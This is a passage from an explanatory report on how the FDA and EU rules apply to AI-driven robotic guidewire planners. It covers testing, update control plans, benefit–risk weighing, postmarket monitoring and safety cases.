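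| Failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions | Results in hold-out anatomies, separately for each type of aortic arch |
| Automation bias | How often clinicians catch an error when no alarm sounds |
| Loss of situational awareness | How well clinicians take over after a long stretch of watching |

Half of these risks concern the people who use the device, so testing only the robot would leave those risks untested. Testing alone also doesn't reduce any risk. A bench test may show that the wire springs forward at a sharp bend, but patients are safer only once the developer changes the planner, adds a limit or excludes people with such bends. The developer then has to test again.

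The list does not include variation between training runs or give any pass marks. Agler says only that mitigations should reduce risks to an acceptable level. She urges developers to consult the FDA early, and the agency aims to give written feedback within about 70 days of a request.

### Closed loops, benefits and risks

The FDA has guidance for devices with physiological closed-loop control, and Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* reported the final version. These devices measure a variable in the patient's body, such as blood oxygen, and automatically adjust treatment to keep it near a target. The guidance covers the whole loop, including faulty sensors, differences in how patients respond, the fallback when the controller can't continue, and whether staff stay alert enough to step in.

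A learned planner that doses insulin or an anaesthetic fits this description, but a guidewire planner doesn't, because it controls the position of an instrument rather than a state of the body. Its developer could still usefully answer the same questions, such as what the robot does if the X-ray image freezes, and whether it detects the freeze or keeps steering towards a target from an old position.

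The FDA also has guidance on weighing benefits against risks in premarket approval and De Novo requests. Reviewers consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, and how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are. They also consider the uncertainty in the evidence, the alternatives available to patients and how much risk patients will accept. The guidance has no formula for combining these factors, so two reviewers who agree on the facts could still prefer different planners.

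The FDA considers what alternatives patients have, which could help a developer who seeks authorisation for a guidewire planner only in hospitals without a specialist. The developer would then need evidence from such hospitals, where a perforation is harder to treat.

### Approving an update in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make specified updates without a new submission for each one. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

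A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes the data, the retraining method and the acceptance criteria, all chosen before the update is made. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the FDA also recommends stating on the label that the device has such a plan, so hospitals would at least know that the software may change.

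For a guidewire planner, a plan might let the developer retrain the same network on more patients' scans while keeping the catheter, inputs and speed limits the same. Extending the planner from right-sided to left-sided clots would probably need a new submission, because it would change the use the FDA had authorised.

The retrained planner would have to pass tests on patient anatomies held out of its training, and each update would need at least some new ones. A developer who reuses the same test set every time will gradually favour planners that suit those patients.

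A new planner could also meet the same overall pass mark as the old one while harming different patients. Suppose each planner fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated anatomies, but only five of those anatomies are the same. The new planner then fails in 15 anatomies where the old one succeeded. Clinicians who have learned where the old planner fails would be watching at the wrong moments. The developer should therefore run both versions on the same cases and report the new failures separately.

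Small declines in reliability can also add up across updates. If the plan allows any version that is no more than 1 percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the failure rate from 2% to 7% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

The developer would also have to retest the components that work with the planner. A monitor trained on the old planner's failures may miss new ones, and its alarm threshold may not suit the new planner's movements. If the plan covered only the planner's success rate, the developer could release an update with a monitor that no longer catches failures reliably.

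In regulation, results from several training runs matter most when the FDA authorises a plan for retraining, because the agency is relying on the training method to produce planners that nobody has seen yet. How far it can trust a new planner that passes testing depends on how often the method produces bad ones.

Suppose an unacceptable planner has a 5% chance of passing the tests and an acceptable one has a 90% chance. If the developer retrains until a planner passes, the risk is:

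| Share of retrained planners that are unacceptable | Chance that the planner that passes is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 33% |

A method that usually fails is therefore dangerous even with a fairly strict test. Before applying, the developer could estimate the first column by rehearsing the update, retraining with 20 seeds and testing every planner thoroughly. If all 20 were acceptable, the true share of unacceptable planners could still be as high as 14%, but the chance of releasing one would be only about 0.9%. The rehearsal would probably have to run in simulation, so it would miss any fault that appears only with real instruments.

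### A discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence it expects. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but Covington's lawyers think formal policy could be months or years away.

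The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Most of the guidewire planners probably fall outside this definition, since they output four numbers for the motors. But a diffusion policy, which generates movements much as an image generator makes pictures, might fall inside it, and so might the gallbladder robot's upper network, which gives instructions in words. Two planners could then do the same job with the same risk and face different rules, even though what a planner does matters more to patients than the kind of network it uses.

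The FDA describes risk along two axes. The first is the system's activity, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides into four levels: offering information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Any planner that steers a wire through the brain's arteries would rank near the top of both axes. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would need, or how the combinations relate to device Classes I, II and III.

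The FDA is considering a competency assessment to evaluate these devices before marketing, based loosely on how clinicians qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgement rather than her response to every situation she might meet, and she then works under supervision. For a device, the first stage would be benchmarking with standard tests outside the clinic. The second would be clinical confirmation, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as ranging from tests on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study.

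The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a candidate who handles ten difficult cases well will not do something bizarre in an easy one, because people's abilities tend to go together. But a planner that navigates a tortuous artery may still get stuck at an ordinary junction whose layout is new to it. The comparison does support a strict rule that each retrained planner should have to pass its own assessment, just as each doctor has to qualify individually, however good her medical school.

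Shadow deployment, one option for clinical confirmation, would also reveal less about a planner than about a program that reads scans. The software runs during real care, but its output has no effect. A guidewire planner could propose a movement at every step while the clinician steers, and researchers could count the disagreements. But because the clinician makes every movement, the test would never show how one planner error leads to the next, which is how planners trained to imitate clinicians often fail.

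Lenz sees a more basic gap in the discussion paper, which does not explain how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary. Manufacturers are supposed to derive a device's pass marks from those requirements. The FDA asks for advice on endpoints and sample sizes, so it hasn't settled those either.

### Less certainty before marketing, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before marketing in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Its rules for automated insulin controllers such as Control-IQ already let it require data collection after marketing to look for rare adverse events. Lenz notes that the agency's benefit–risk guidance also allows some questions about effectiveness to wait for later data, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade.

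The case for the exchange is that waiting provides less certainty than it seems to. Trials miss rare injuries and can't reveal faults introduced by later updates, as the record of insulin pumps shows. Meanwhile, patients who live far from a specialist go without a device that might have helped them.

If a planner causes perforations, the first 3,000 people it treats face that risk whether they are treated in a trial before marketing or as patients afterwards. But trial participants have agreed to take part in an experiment, researchers record every outcome, and an independent committee can stop the trial early. Patients treated after marketing may have none of these protections unless the FDA makes them a condition of authorisation.

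The strongest reason for caution is that monitoring may not work. Suppose the FDA would accept one perforation per 1,000 procedures and authorises a planner after 299 procedures without one. A planner with five times the acceptable rate has a 22% chance of passing this test. A hospital network that used it for 3,000 procedures a year would have about 15 perforations a year instead of three. If hospitals report every perforation, the fifth report will arrive after about four months on average. If they report only one in five, the FDA will receive about three reports a year, the same number it would expect from an acceptable planner with full reporting.

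Regulators and developers are also still working out how to monitor AI devices. In September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how these devices perform in use (Malek, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). MedTech Dive reports that final guidance on AI-enabled device software was among the documents the agency would finish only if resources allowed. It would be risky to replace premarket evidence with a monitoring system that is still being developed.

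The FDA may not have the legal power to make the exchange, and the discussion paper leaves this open. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for evaluation before marketing fit existing processes, while the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) considers new legislation almost certainly necessary. A promise to monitor does little to protect patients if the regulator can't enforce it or withdraw the device quickly.

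A fair version of the exchange would require the manufacturer to count every procedure as well as every injury, and would specify in advance which results would lead to the planner being suspended. Even then, the exchange would be better suited to harms that do little lasting damage, such as wasted contrast dye, than to perforations.

### Medical devices and AI in Europe

In the EU, all but the lowest-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems that both measure a patient's condition and decide the treatment in Class III, the highest-risk class, along with catheters and guidewires made specifically for the arteries of the brain. Manufacturers of Class III devices generally have to carry out a clinical investigation, and they must update their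 safety reports at least once a year.

The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. It also requires software to be repeatable and reliable in its intended use. The second requirement applies to the finished product, so a developer can meet it with one consistent frozen planner, however much the planners from other training runs vary.

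The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself. The manufacturer must then manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The manufacturer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate it has to be.

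These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other systems. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in full in the meantime, so a planner must still be tested before it goes on the market.

The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment. The same concerns about retraining apply.

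### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The FDA has recommended one for infusion pumps since 2014, so the idea is not new to medical devices. For a guidewire planner, the main claim might be that it causes a perforation in fewer than 1 in 100 procedures when it steers a named catheter to right-sided clots, in patients with a Type I or II arch, with a clinician at the controls. Several smaller claims would have to support it:

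| Claim | Evidence | Where regulators ask for something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The planner rarely injures the patients it is meant for | Bench, animal and clinical results for each subgroup | Agler's list; EU clinical investigations |
| The limits and fallback work when the planner fails | Tests with deliberate faults, such as a frozen image | Closed-loop guidance |
| The clinician can take over in time | Tests of the planner, monitor and clinician together | Agler's list; the AI Act's rules on oversight |
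| Retraining does not make the planner worse | Rehearsed updates with several seeds; comparison with the authorised version | Change control plan, though not the several seeds |
| Hospitals would notice a rise in injuries | Complete counts of procedures and injuries | FDA and EU monitoring after marketing |

Setting out the argument this way shows which assumptions several claims share. For example, the developer may have used one simulator to test the planner, train the monitor and rehearse the updates. If that simulator models friction incorrectly, three of the five claims lose support at once. A reviewer who read the test reports separately could easily miss this, because each looks convincing on its own.

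A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision someone has already made. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and did not include the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking independent reviewers to look for ways the main claim could be false.

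The regulator also has to agree to the number in that claim. Published descriptions of the FDA's September draft mention no maximum failure rate, and neither do Agler's slides or the two EU laws. One reason to leave it out is that the acceptable rate depends on the procedure. One perforation in 100 procedures might be acceptable for removing a clot that would otherwise kill the patient, but not for placing an electrode the patient could live without. But a developer who proposes the limit only after seeing her results can choose one that her planner already meets. She and the regulator should therefore agree on the limit, and on the number of training runs she has to report, before the main tests begin.
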